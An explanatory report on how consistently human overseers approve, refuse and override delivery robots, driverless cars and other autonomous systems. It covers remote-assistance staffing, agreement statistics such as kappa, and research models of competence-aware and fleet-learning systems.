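# Consistent human feedback across fleets of autonomous AI systems

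## What consistent feedback means when people oversee many machines

Delivery robots, driverless cars and software agents do most of their work alone, but people called overseers still approve, refuse, correct, rate or override some of what they do. A fleet is a set of such systems running at once, often on shared software, under a smaller group of overseers. Each response from an overseer is a feedback signal, and so is silence when the overseer watches and lets the system carry on. Feedback is consistent when overseers give similar signals in similar cases.

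In a hypothetical city, four remote operators support sixty delivery robots. A robot stops where a parked van blocks the pavement and sends a request to go round by the road, with a proposed path and a camera image. The operator on shift sees a quiet street and approves. The next morning, another robot with the same software stops behind the same van, in the same light traffic, and sends the same request. A different operator remembers a robot that got stuck last winter trying to climb back over a kerb, and he refuses. Neither operator was careless, and the company has no written rule for this situation. But only one customer gets lunch on time, and the robots' software has now received opposite answers to two requests that its sensors can't distinguish.

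### Who the overseers are

Starship, which runs small pavement delivery robots, first needed two or three people to monitor each one. Starship's *Robots rolling around the community* (2022) reports that one person could by then oversee tens of robots, "confirming a robot's decisions" and helping where necessary. The Korean delivery platform Baemin increased its number of robots per operator faster. It launched in Seoul in February 2025 with two or three robots per remote operator, and now has more than 20, according to The Korea Times' *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (2026). The platform's owner attributes the increase to operators no longer watching every robot and instead receiving a task only when a robot needs help.

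Driverless cars work similarly. Waymo (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 vehicles per agent, though not every vehicle is on the road at once and no agent has a fixed set of cars. US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about remote assistance in February 2026, and Aurora (2026), May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox all replied by letter. According to the letters, a Waymo agent typically handles a request in seconds, then returns to a general pool to wait for the next vehicle. About half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. So a car that sends two requests on one trip will quite likely reach two different people, perhaps on different continents.

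People also oversee AI systems other than vehicles. A rater reads two answers from a language model and marks the better one, and the developer trains the model on a large number of these marks from many raters. Programmers who run several coding agents at once are a newer group of overseers. An agent pauses before it runs a command or changes a file, and the programmer approves the action, refuses it, or allows the agent to repeat it in future without asking.

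### What a feedback signal does

The first effect of human feedback is to settle the case at hand. An agent's reply can determine whether a stopped car moves, even though the seven car companies all insist that the vehicle's software makes the final decision and can reject unsafe advice. Waymo adds that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests for help before an agent answers.

A signal may also train the system. According to Motional's letter, path plans that a person has reviewed can become training data, and the company plans to share the lessons across the fleet. Roughly 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual static obstacles, and that share has since fallen to about 6%. Motional credits better lane-change and avoidance software but does not say how much agents' answers contributed. The change in share also doesn't show how many requests there were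 in total. The framework behind Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023) formalizes the same arrangement. All the robots run one control policy and learn from every human intervention, and the framework assumes that the human supervisors share one policy too.

Finally, people may let a system do more on its own after a run of approvals. The head of Baemin's robotics lab told The Korea Times that the company had gradually moved decisions from people to the system. A similar design in academic research, the competence-aware system, adjusts its own independence based on the responses it predicts from its overseer.

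How much harm inconsistent feedback does depends on what the feedback affects. If a signal only settles the case at hand, the result of inconsistency is minor, such as a late lunch. If the signal also trains software that the robots share, one operator's habit can spread to robots that operator never sees, and so can a colleague's contrary habit.

There is no public data on how often overseers in real fleets contradict one another. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticizes all seven companies for declining to disclose even how often their agents step in. Several of the companies' letters describe audits of whether agents acted correctly, but none gives a figure for how often two agents would answer the same request in the same way.

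### Consistency within, between and across

Within-overseer consistency means that one person responds the same way to similar cases at different times. An operator lacks it if he approves the detour round the van at nine in the morning and refuses an identical one at the end of a long shift. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) calls a person ε-consistent if two identical queries get different responses with probability no greater than ε (epsilon), a small number. An ε of 0.05 allows at most a one-in-twenty chance of contradictory responses. The definition assumes that the person has learned nothing new between the two queries, so it doesn't count an operator as inconsistent if he hears at noon that the kerb on that street is too high and refuses the detour from then on.

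Between-overseer consistency means that different people respond alike to the same case. The two operators in the opening example lack it, even if each is steady from one day to the next. A company can't secure it by hiring reliable individuals, because four operators who each consistently apply their own rule will still send the fleet four sets of answers.

Across-system consistency means giving the same behaviour the same response, whichever system shows it. Suppose robot 12 clipped a bollard last week and robot 14 did not. An operator who now refuses robot 12 a crossing but allows robot 14 to make the same one is judging the robots by their reputations. She is right to do so if robot 12 has a damaged sensor. But if the two robots run identical software on identical hardware, they are equally likely to get across, and her decisions are inconsistent.

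Consistency depends on which cases count as alike, and the overseer and the machine may group cases differently. Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can open push doors but not pull doors, and whose software can't tell them apart. A careful overseer approves every push door and refuses every pull door. Her feedback is consistent, but it looks random in the robot's data. Some of what an engineer would log as human inconsistency may therefore come from a gap in the machine's description of the world, which can't be fixed by working on the overseers.

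### Agreeing and being right

A team's answers are consistent when they match one another. Consistent answers can still be incorrect if they don't match the facts, or the action that a well-informed person would choose.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a plainly wrong answer from a remote assistance agent. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus without crashing.

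Only one agent answered, so the incident is not evidence of inconsistency. Suppose Waymo had sent the same prompt to two more agents. If both had also replied "No", all three would have been consistent but wrong. If one had replied "Yes", the disagreement would have been a useful warning, and the car could have stayed where it was. A company that treats every disagreement as a defect and tries to train it away risks losing such warnings.

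*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as supervision by at least one person, typically with authority to influence the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues hold that oversight works only if this person has the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. They do not require overseers to agree with one another. Overseers who share a false belief about what a robot can do will agree, but they lack the knowledge they need. Self-control bears more directly on consistency. The paper gives the example of a job monitoring autonomous vehicles that is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, and someone in that state will probably not treat like cases alike.

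### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases in which two people gave the same response. It can mislead badly when one response is much more common than the other, as approval tends to be. Suppose two overseers each judge the same 100 actions, with these (invented) results:

| | Second approves | Second refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approves | 80 | 8 | 88 |
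| First refuses | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 85 of 100 actions, approving 80 and refusing 5. This 85% agreement rate can overstate their consistency, because two people who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither looks at the screen. The first approves 88% of actions and the second 87%. If each approved actions at random at those rates, both would approve 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.6% of actions and both would refuse 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.6%, so they would agree on about 78% by chance.

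Kappa, the usual correction, expresses the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.31

(The result uses the unrounded chance figure, 0.7812.) A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These two overseers scored less than a third because they rarely agreed on refusals. At least one of them refused 20 of the actions, but both refused only 5. A safety team most needs its people to agree on refusals, and percent agreement hides these disagreements because it also counts the many easy approvals.

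Kappa also has a weakness, since it depends on the mix of cases as well as on the judges. If the same two people again split on 15 of 100 actions, but both approved 43 and both refused 42, agreement would still be 85% while kappa would rise to 0.70. Comparing kappas from two fleets means little unless the share of refusals is similar in both, so it is best to report the raw counts too.

Neither number measures correctness, but the disagreements do imply a minimum error rate. If each action has one right answer, exactly one of the two overseers is wrong whenever they disagree. The 15 disagreements therefore mean that at least 15 of the 200 answers are wrong, an average error rate of at least 7.5%. The true rate could be much higher, because both overseers could be wrong on any of the 85 actions where they agreed.

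Both measures are also hard to apply in practice, because they require two people to judge the same case and usually only one person answers each request in a working fleet. A company has to replay recorded requests to a second operator, or to the same operator some weeks later if it wants to check within-overseer consistency. Waymo already replays real recorded events to its agents in training, so at least one company has the recordings it would need.

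### Four levels of autonomy

The feedback an overseer can give depends on how much the system may do before a person gets involved. Basich and colleagues set out four levels of autonomy, which they think suit a wide range of robots and vehicles.

| Level of autonomy | What the person does | Possible signals |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Carries out the action by hand | None; the person acts in the system's place |
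| Approval first | Answers before the system acts | Approval or refusal |
| Supervised | Watches, and takes over if needed | Override or no response |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | None |

The levels attach to an action in a situation, and not to the machine as a whole. One robot might roll along an empty pavement unsupervised, need approval at a crossing and wait for a person to take it through a heavy door. (The numbered levels of SAE International, the engineering standards body, do a different job: they classify driving systems.)

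Inconsistency looks different at each level of supervision. When a robot needs approval before it acts, every request gets an explicit yes or no, so answers are easy to compare, and a refusal leaves the robot where it was. A supervised robot is already moving when the overseer steps in, and an override takes it wherever she chooses. Silence is harder to interpret because the overseer may have judged the action sound or may have been looking at another robot, and the system records the same signal for both. Without supervision, there are no signals to conflict, but the system also has no feedback from which to learn that it was given too much freedom.

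Real operations fit the scheme loosely. May Mobility's agents approve driving choices that the vehicle proposes. This is approval first, except that the vehicle's software can still reject the approved plan. Of the seven companies, only Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car directly, as a last resort and at no more than 10 mph. The prompt about the school bus was a question of fact, so the agent's "No" was formally neither an approval nor a refusal, but the car drove on as if it were an approval.

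Formal models, simulations, laboratory experiments and records of overseers at work provide evidence on how much overseers differ and what the consequences are. Evidence on the remedies comes from trials of shared feedback criteria (written rules, with examples, for when to approve, refuse or override) and of training overseers before deployment.

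## How a system learns its autonomy from one overseer

The four levels of autonomy come from a formal model of one machine and one person. Basich and colleagues wanted a robot that would need less help as it gathered evidence of what its overseer would allow. Developers can set the levels before launch, but tests can make a robot look more capable than it is, and a cautious setting wastes people's time. A competence-aware system starts from the developers' settings and adjusts them in response to feedback. The model is the simplest case for studying the effects of inconsistent feedback, because any inconsistency comes from a single overseer.

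### The three models

The domain model describes the robot's task and surroundings as a stochastic shortest path problem. It contains a set of states (the situations the robot can be in), a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the cost of each action, a start and a goal. For a delivery robot, one state might be "at the Mill Road crossing, light traffic" and one action "cross". A policy assigns an action to every state, and the best policy reaches the goal at the lowest expected cost.

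The autonomy model lists the levels of autonomy and records which of them the robot may use for each action in each state. Some of these limits are permanent, such as a legal ban on self-driving in a school zone. Others are cautious starting points that can change later. Using a level can also have a drawback, such as the time a car spends waiting for a remote operator to become free.

The feedback model describes the signals the overseer can give, the effort each kind of help requires from her, and where she would take the robot if she took control. Its central part is the feedback profile, the estimated probability of each signal for a given action, state and level. The robot starts with a default guess, often that all signals are equally likely, and corrects it as signals arrive.

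The planner combines the three models, so its policy chooses a level as well as an action at every step. The state also records the level the robot used last, because an overseer who is already watching may be less likely to override than one who has just looked up from other work.

### What happens at each level

The planner needs to predict where the robot will end up, and the prediction depends on the level of autonomy. T is the probability that the robot's own attempt leads to a particular new state, and H is the probability that the overseer would take the robot there if she had control.

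| Level of autonomy | Probability of reaching the new state |
|---|---|
| Human control | H |
| Approval first | P(approval) × T, plus P(refusal) if the "new" state is where the robot already stands |
| Supervised | P(no response) × T + P(override) × H |
| Unsupervised | T |

Suppose a robot gets over the Mill Road crossing on 90% of its own attempts and otherwise ends up back at the kerb. At the approval-first level, if its overseer approves 80% of requests, the robot gets across 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time. If she instead watches and overrides 10% of attempts, and always gets the robot across when she overrides, the figure is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 91%. Multiplying the probabilities assumes she is as likely to override an attempt that would have worked as one that would have failed. A good overseer would mostly override attempts that would have failed, so the robot would get across more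 often.

The planner then compares whole routes, taking into account how much human help each would need. It may take the robot round a car park to avoid a crossing where the overseer often steps in. Her feedback therefore affects where the robot goes, as well as how closely someone has to watch it.

### Competence belongs to the human-machine pair

In ordinary speech, a robot's competence at crossing roads would be its success rate. Basich and colleagues define it as the level of autonomy with the lowest expected cost, given the overseer's true probabilities of approving, refusing and overriding:

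competence(state, action) = the level that minimizes expected total cost, given the overseer's true feedback distribution

*Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), the longer journal version of the work, reports a later driving simulation in which human control costs 10, an approval request 2, supervision 1 and unsupervised operation nothing. A refusal adds 3 and an override adds 10. Suppose one overseer stops 5% of a robot's attempts at a crossing and another stops 95% of the same robot's attempts there. Neither will let it cross unsupervised, and after a refusal the robot hands over to the person.

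| Level of autonomy | Expected cost, overseer who stops 5% | Expected cost, overseer who stops 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | 10 | 10 |
| Approval first | 2.65 | 14.35 |
| Supervised | 1.5 | 10.5 |

If the overseer stops a share p of attempts, asking for approval first costs 2 + 13p and supervision costs 1 + 10p. The table leaves out travel costs. The robot's competence is supervised operation with the first overseer and human control with the second, though its sensors, software and motors are the same.

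Basich and colleagues point out that, under their definition, the system is only as competent as its overseer believes it to be. An overseer who underrates it holds it back, however well it would have done. The advantage is that a robot can respect limits without being given the reasons for them. For example, an overseer may stop a robot because she sees black ice that its sensors miss. But the robot will also obey her if she wrongly believes that it can't climb a kerb.

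### Asking before trying a new level

A robot can't learn how its overseer responds at a level of autonomy it never uses. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, usually solves this by trying actions at random, but it is dangerous for a delivery robot to try crossing roads unsupervised. Basich and colleagues therefore use gated exploration, in which the robot considers only levels next to those it already has, favours the ones with lower expected cost, and must get the overseer's permission before it adds one.

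In the journal version's example, a car may overtake parked vehicles only with a driver ready to step in. According to its records, the driver hardly ever overrides it in daylight with a clear view and little traffic. The car requests permission to overtake unsupervised in those conditions, and if the driver agrees, the permission covers only those conditions.

Basich and colleagues call a system level-safe if it may use only autonomy levels that its overseer would allow. They prove that a system that starts level-safe remains so under gated exploration. This guarantee is weaker than the name suggests, because it depends on the overseer's willingness and not the robot's skill. If she would let a robot cross unsupervised at a blind corner, the system is still level-safe when the robot crosses. The papers assume that she understands the robot well enough to stop it from attempting anything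 it can't do.

### What the convergence theorem promises

A system is level-optimal if it uses its competence level in every state. Basich and colleagues prove that a competence-aware system will become level-optimal eventually, whatever feedback profile it starts with, if four conditions hold:

- The overseer is ε-consistent, meaning that she gives the same response to the same state and action with probability at least 1 − ε.
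- Her response probabilities don't change over time.
- The robot keeps meeting every combination of state and action, without limit.
- An unbroken path of levels, all of which she would allow at least sometimes, leads from where the robot starts to its competence.

The proof first applies the law of large numbers. If the overseer's probabilities stay fixed, the share of each signal in the robot's records approaches the true probability, and eventually further signals stop changing which level the robot estimates is best. Exploration then takes the robot to that level, since it has some chance of selecting any neighbouring level and permission is possible at each step of the path.

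The last condition is easy to break. Suppose an overseer would let a robot cross a quiet street unsupervised but refuses to watch it cross. A robot that starts at the approval level has to pass through supervised operation to reach the unsupervised level, so it never gets there.

The proof depends little on the ε in the first condition. An overseer who answers every request by tossing a coin also has fixed probabilities, so the robot's estimate will settle at 50%. Basich and colleagues note that the system still converges if feedback looks random, though possibly to a low competence. The theorem guarantees that the robot will find the best level of autonomy for the feedback it gets, even if that means a person doing the job by hand permanently. It doesn't protect against inconsistent feedback or limit how long convergence takes.

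(The papers' definitions of ε differ a little. The one that compares two identical queries is stricter, since an overseer who gives her usual answer 95% of the time will contradict herself on about 9.5% of such pairs. The journal version uses ε for the probability of the correct answer, so its 0.9 is an ε of 0.1 here.)

### An overseer who is still learning

Feedback can look inconsistent even when nobody is careless. A new overseer refuses crossings that she approves a month later, after watching the robot manage them. Both answers are reasonable given what she had seen at the time, but the robot's records contain a refusal and an approval for the same situation.

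This breaks the condition that her probabilities stay fixed, and Basich and colleagues admit that it may be unrealistic to expect an overseer to know the system well from the start. They argue that her responses will settle as long as the robot's abilities don't change, and that the early mistakes will then matter less and less. That is true in the long run, but the early mistakes can affect the robot's estimates for a while. Suppose the robot only counts answers, and its overseer approves half of the first 20 requests at a crossing and every request after that. She has to approve another 180 before the recorded approval rate reaches 95%.

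The robot's abilities may also change during that time. A software update can make earlier refusals out of date, and the overseer then has to relearn what the robot can do. Basich and colleagues leave faster relearning after such changes to future work.

### A door that is sometimes heavy

The other innocent explanation is that the overseer uses a feature of the situation that the robot's model leaves out, as in the earlier example of the robot that can't tell push doors from pull doors. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example and proposes a way for the robot to find the missing feature itself.

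A robot's model records only that a door is closed. Its overseer approves half of its requests to open closed doors and refuses the other half. Once the model includes the size of the door, the same answers fall into two groups. With invented counts to go with the paper's percentages, the records look like this:

| State in the robot's model | Requests | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed door | 40 | 20 (50%) | 20 (50%) |
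| Closed door, light | 20 | 20 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| Closed door, heavy | 20 | 0 (0%) | 20 (100%) |

The overseer was perfectly consistent all along.

Adding door size to the model also changes how the robot should work. At the driving simulation's costs, having a person supervise every door and take over at half of them costs an average of 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6 per door. If the robot knows the door size, it can hand heavy doors to a person straight away, at a cost of 10, and ask to open light ones unsupervised, at no cost. The average falls only to 5, but nobody has to stand by at the light doors.

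### Finding the missing feature

Basich and colleagues call a state indiscriminate if, for at least one action, no signal has an estimated probability above 1 − δ. Engineers choose δ (delta), which must be larger than ε, or the overseer's ordinary slips would count as evidence of a missing feature. If they set δ at 0.2, the closed door is indiscriminate, since neither approval nor refusal has an estimated probability above 80%.

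The robot's sensors usually supply more information than its planner uses, because each extra feature multiplies the number of states to plan for. The method searches this unused information:

1. Pick an indiscriminate state and action that the robot has met often enough, at least 30 times in the paper's simulation.
2. Split all the recorded feedback into a training set and a validation set.
3. Measure how strongly each unused feature correlates with the overseer's signals in that state, and shortlist the best.
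4. Train a new feedback profile that includes the shortlisted feature.
5. Test it on the validation set, and keep the feature only if predictions improve by a margin chosen in advance.
6. Add the feature to the planner's model and start again.

The minimum number of meetings matters because small samples are unreliable. An overseer with an ε of 0.05 will give at least one odd answer in three requests about 14% of the time, so one refusal among three closed doors means little. Twenty refusals among 40 are much stronger evidence, because the chance of that many slips is less than one in a trillion. The journal version replaces the fixed minimum with a statistical test of this kind and calls the whole procedure iterative state space refinement.

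Basich and colleagues also give a proof sketch that, in the long run, no indiscriminate states will remain. It assumes that the overseer is ε-consistent and that the robot can sense every feature she uses. One operator refused the detour round the parked van because he remembered a stuck robot. No sensor records that memory, so the search can't find it. The search might instead select a feature that happens to correlate with his refusals, but Basich and colleagues warn that such a feature may fail elsewhere.

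The method selects whatever features predict the overseer's answers, regardless of whether her reasons are good. In the journal version's example, a driver is uncomfortable about the queue behind his car, so he takes over even though the car is waiting safely. Once the car's model includes the vehicle behind, it predicts his overrides well and the car plans around them. The method could select time of day in the same way if an overseer refuses more requests when she is tired. The robot would then model her fatigue accurately but treat it as a feature of its environment.

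### What the simulations found

The first simulation sends a robot across a campus with parcels. It meets crossings with varying traffic and doors in three colours, and the meaning of the colours changes from building to building. At these obstacles it may at first use only human control or approval first. Basich and colleagues ran one version with a single fixed delivery and another with random start and end points, ten times each. On the fixed delivery, the share of actions at each level changed as follows:

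| Level of autonomy | Episode 0 | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Approval first | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

By episode 150, the robot used its competence level in almost all the states it could still reach under its current plan. Across the whole map, the share of states where it did so stayed at about 90% because the robot had settled on a route and no longer visited most other places. With random deliveries, the share across the whole map reached about 95% by episode 150 and close to 100% by episode 450.

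The robot took about 275 feedback signals to reach near-optimal levels on the fixed delivery and about 375 on the random ones. Most came early, and all were by-products of help the robot needed anyway, so the overseer did no extra work to label data. In a third simulation, a car that had to pass an obstacle in its lane reached almost 90% with fewer than 60 signals.

The missing-feature simulation used a similar campus, but the overseer's answers now depended on features outside the robot's starting model: visibility at crossings, the size of doors, and whether they opened by pushing or pulling. On 5% of occasions the program picked a signal at random. To make the search harder, Basich and colleagues included misleading features, such as a door colour that matched door size perfectly in one building. (The paper reports a δ of 0.95, which is outside its own permitted range, so the threshold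 they actually used is unclear.)

With random deliveries, the system that could add features reached the right autonomy level in nearly 100% of states, while the one that couldn't improved by only a few percentage points. On a fixed delivery, the system without added features never reached 40%, even on the states it had visited. It was more than 40 points behind the other system, despite receiving over 100 more signals. Both systems received random answers at the same 5% rate, so the gap came from the missing features. The search for features failed once, on the fixed delivery, because that route used only one crossing, so visibility never varied and the data contained nothing to find.

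In the journal version, Basich and colleagues vary the overseer's consistency directly, setting ε to 0, 0.1 and 0.2 for a simulated car on a map of Amherst, Massachusetts. The system reached the right level in all reachable states each time, but at 0.2 it needed roughly twice as many signals. That is the clearest figure in these papers for the effect of within-overseer inconsistency, which in this setting added time and effort.

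They also tried an overseer whose ε starts at 0.4 and falls by 0.1 after each route. The system learned about as fast as with the steadier overseers, which they take as evidence that a poor initial understanding does little damage. But the test is gentle, because the overseer is perfect by the fifth of 100 routes, and few real employees learn a new machine that quickly.

All the overseers were computer programs that followed fixed rules, even when granting a new level of autonomy. In the Amherst simulation, the program allowed unsupervised operation if the estimated chance of an override was below 15%. More importantly, the programs' mistakes were random. A person who underrates a robot makes mistakes in one direction, and those don't average out. The simulations show that the learning method copes with random mistakes, but they don't test what happens when an overseer holds a capable robot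 back. The journal version includes some override data from two real safety drivers, but doesn't use it to test whether the system converges.

### The two proposed remedies

Basich and colleagues suggest two ways to speed up convergence in one sentence of the 2020 paper that introduced the model. They propose a training phase at the start of deployment, in which the overseer watches the system and learns what to expect of it, and standardized feedback criteria that overseers know about. The missing-features paper suggests both again as a partial remedy for differences in overseers' perspectives, preferences or understanding of the system. A 2023 dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, extends the model to several operators. None of the three works tests either method, even in simulation.

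The model suggests that training would keep an overseer's early mistakes out of the robot's records, or at least shorten the period in which she makes them. Shared feedback criteria could lower ε, and they could also reduce the missing-feature problem if they refer only to things the robot can sense. A rule to refuse heavy doors helps a robot that can measure a door's size, but a robot that can't will still record both approvals and refusals for what looks like the same door. If the training or the criteria underrate the robot's abilities, its overseer will refuse more consistently, and the system will settle sooner on a level of autonomy that is too low.

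## Models of fleets with several overseers

A competence-aware system adjusts its autonomy to fit one person's answers. In a fleet, each request goes to whichever overseer is free. A system that treats all the answers as coming from one person therefore models an average of the overseers rather than the one who handles a given request.

### What pooling costs

Suppose, with invented figures, that a request for approval carries a penalty of 1, a refusal adds 12 for the delay and extra work, and handing the task to a person straight away carries a penalty of 4. Overseer A approves 95% of requests, overseer B approves 45%, and each is on duty half the time. The average penalty for a request is then 1 + 12 × 0.05 = 1.6 when A answers and 1 + 12 × 0.55 = 7.6 when B does.

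A system that pools A's and B's answers records a 70% approval rate and estimates an average loss of 4.6 per request. Handing over a task has a loss of only 4, so the system hands over every task, even on A's shifts. A system that can see the duty roster sends requests to A and hands tasks over on B's shifts, with an average loss of 2.8.

| Overseers | What the system does | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
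| A and B differ, answers pooled | Always hands over | 4 |
| A and B differ, roster available | Asks A, hands over under B | 2.8 |
| Both approve 95% | Always asks | 1.6 |
| Both approve 70% | Always hands over | 4 |
| Both approve 45% | Always hands over | 4 |

Agreement alone does not lower the cost here. If A becomes as strict as B, the cost stays at 4, and the company loses the saving that a roster would have given it. Asking becomes cheaper than handing over only if the two agree on an approval rate above 75%. Even then, the higher rate is an improvement only if the extra approvals are sound, because the calculation leaves out the cost of accidents.

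The pooled system's records never reveal the mistake, because once it always hands over, it no longer asks A.

The damage depends on the mix of overseers. If A answered nine requests in ten, the pooled approval rate would be 90% and the system would always ask, at an average cost of 2.2. With the roster, the average cost would fall only to 1.84.

### Putting the overseer into the robot's model

Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023), in *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*, extend the competence-aware system to a team of people. They have in mind a fleet of delivery vehicles with a smaller group of remote operators. Their version drops three assumptions that they attribute to the original: that there is only one operator, that she is perfectly consistent, and that her own performance is safe and never varies. (The second is a little harsh, since the original convergence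 theorem allows for an ε-consistent overseer.)

In the new model, each operator has a state, such as busy, tired or on a poor connection. The model also records conditions that affect everyone, such as the weather, the time of day and how many other vehicles need help. The feedback profile now depends on these states, so the system can predict different approval rates for A and B. The cost the model assigns to an operator's help also depends on them, as does where she would take the robot if she took control.

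The planner also predicts how the operators' states will change. If the local operator is usually free again within a few minutes, a robot might make an easy delivery first and reach the difficult junction when she can help. Mahmud and colleagues describe this as improving the chance of meeting "the right operator in the right state". The robot's behaviour can also change an operator's state, for instance when it enters a hazardous area and an alert calls her away from other work.

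The convergence theorem for a single overseer also holds for several, so the system eventually finds the best level of autonomy for each operator in each state. But this requires the system to keep encountering every situation in every combination of operator states. Four operators who can each be fresh, tired or busy have 3⁴ = 81 joint states, and including the weather in the model adds more.

Mahmud and colleagues illustrate the difference this makes with a robot that has two possible destinations. One is worth 100 but lies across ice beside water, and the other is worth 10 and lies across ordinary ground. An expert operator can steer the robot safely over the ice, but it would probably slide into the water if it drove itself or if an apprentice steered it. The operator on duty is equally likely to be an expert or an apprentice.

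The original competence-aware system can't distinguish expert operators from non-experts. It estimates that operators cross the ice successfully about half the time, and because the task prohibits entering the water, it always takes the 10. The contextual system tries for the 100 whenever an expert is available, driving itself over ordinary ground and handing over control only for the ice. Its average is 55 before subtracting the cost of help.

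### How much the extra information helped

Mahmud and colleagues tested the model in two simulations. In one, a drone photographs four sites, and its operator may be available, partly available or busy with other drones.

| Model | Reward for the task | Cost of human help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator does everything | 262.5 | 240.8 | 21.7 |
| Single-overseer competence-aware system | 260.0 | 143.7 | 116.0 |
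| Contextual competence-aware system | 212.6 | 24.4 | 188.2 |

The contextual system had the lowest reward for the photography itself. It ranked first overall because it used about a sixth as much human help as the single-overseer system, so a company that cared more about pictures than about operators' time might choose differently. These figures assume that each system already has correct estimates. When the systems had to learn them, the contextual system reached the right level of autonomy in every case, while the single-overseer system did so in only 78% of cases.

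The other simulation is closer to the fleets in this report's first section. A delivery vehicle can get help from a local operator, who is sometimes busy, or from a distant one, who is always available but has an unreliable connection. The distant operator's approvals have a consistency of 0.8 on a good connection and 0.7 on a bad one. On all eight routes, the contextual system's costs were lower than the single-overseer system's, by 1% to 19%.

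When the weather and time of day stayed fixed, the single-overseer system slowly learned the right levels for the actions it took. When they varied, its share of correct levels fluctuated and fell as low as 70%. It also sent operators about twice as many queries.

These gains depend on the system always being able to observe each operator's state, which Mahmud and colleagues consider a reasonable assumption for a remote team. Software can easily log which operators are on duty and which are busy, but it can't log which are tired or which still remember a robot that got stuck last winter.

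### When the overseer's state is hidden

Costen, Rigter and colleagues, in *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (2022), treat the operator's state as hidden. At each step, their system gives control to either the operator or the automatic controller. It has a separate model of how the operator performs in each state, and after every action it uses the result to update the probability of each state.

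In their drone example, an alert operator takes a good photo 90% of the time, a tired one 30% and the autopilot 60%. Suppose the system puts the chance that the operator is alert at 80%, and her next photo is bad. Bayes' rule gives the new chance:

P(alert | bad photo) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.36

Her expected success rate drops from 78% to 52%. That is below the autopilot's rate, so the autopilot should take the next photo if success rate is the only consideration.

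Over 2,000 simulated flights, this method used less petrol than two simpler models that didn't learn from the operator's results. It also coped better when the designers misjudged how soon she would tire. A second test, also without human participants, used the video game Angry Birds, with two programs of different skill standing in for the player.

The model covers only who is in control, with no approval level, and works out each controller's plan separately. In the ice example, the robot's own plan leads to the lesser destination, so an expert has to take over early and drive across ground that the robot could have managed alone. Mahmud and colleagues tested a version of the model that could observe operators' states and took the cost of help into account. It scored 174.9 on their drone task, not far below the contextual system's 188.2. Most of the gain over the single-overseer system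 may therefore have come from tracking the operator's state, though the models differ in other ways.

Learning from results is harder when the overseer's job is to approve or refuse. A bad photo is evidence about the photographer, but when an overseer refuses to let a robot cross, nobody finds out whether it would have made it. The method could learn that an overseer is strict, but it would struggle to learn whether her strictness is justified.

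### Several robots, one operator

*Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to several robots that share one operator of unknown skill. Planning for all the robots jointly soon becomes impractical. In the paper's tests, a joint planner needed about 10.5 minutes per decision with two robots and about 193 minutes with three.

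In one model, robots bid for an operator's help in an auction. Each robot calculates how much better it expects to do with her help than without it, and bids that difference plus a bonus for reducing uncertainty about her skill. The operator helps the robot with the highest positive bid, and all the robots update a shared estimate of her skill from the result. The bonus is included because a robot that considered only its own task would undervalue what the others could learn from watching her.

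In a simulated city with four robots, the auction earned an average reward of −132, compared with −200 for a method that assumes the operator's success rates are known. The rewards are negative because each move reduces the reward. The operator was again simulated, and her skill didn't change during a run. Costen, Gautier and colleagues leave teams of operators and changing performance to future work.

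### Interactive fleet learning

Contextual and stochastic-operator models are used to decide when a robot should rely on a person. In interactive fleet learning, the robots also learn the task itself from people's corrections. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem for N robots and a smaller number M of human supervisors. At each step, an allocation rule assigns supervisors to robots, with at most one robot per supervisor and one supervisor per robot.

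The aim is to maximize the return on human effort:

return on human effort = expected value of [(M / N) × total reward of the fleet / (1 + total human time)]

Suppose 100 robots with 10 supervisors earn one point for each of 600 completed tasks and use 299 units of human time. The return is 0.1 × 600 / 300 = 0.2. If a better allocation rule lets the robots complete the same tasks with 149 units, the return doubles to 0.4. The formula doesn't measure whether the supervisors agree, so disagreements lower the return only if they slow the robots down or use up human time.

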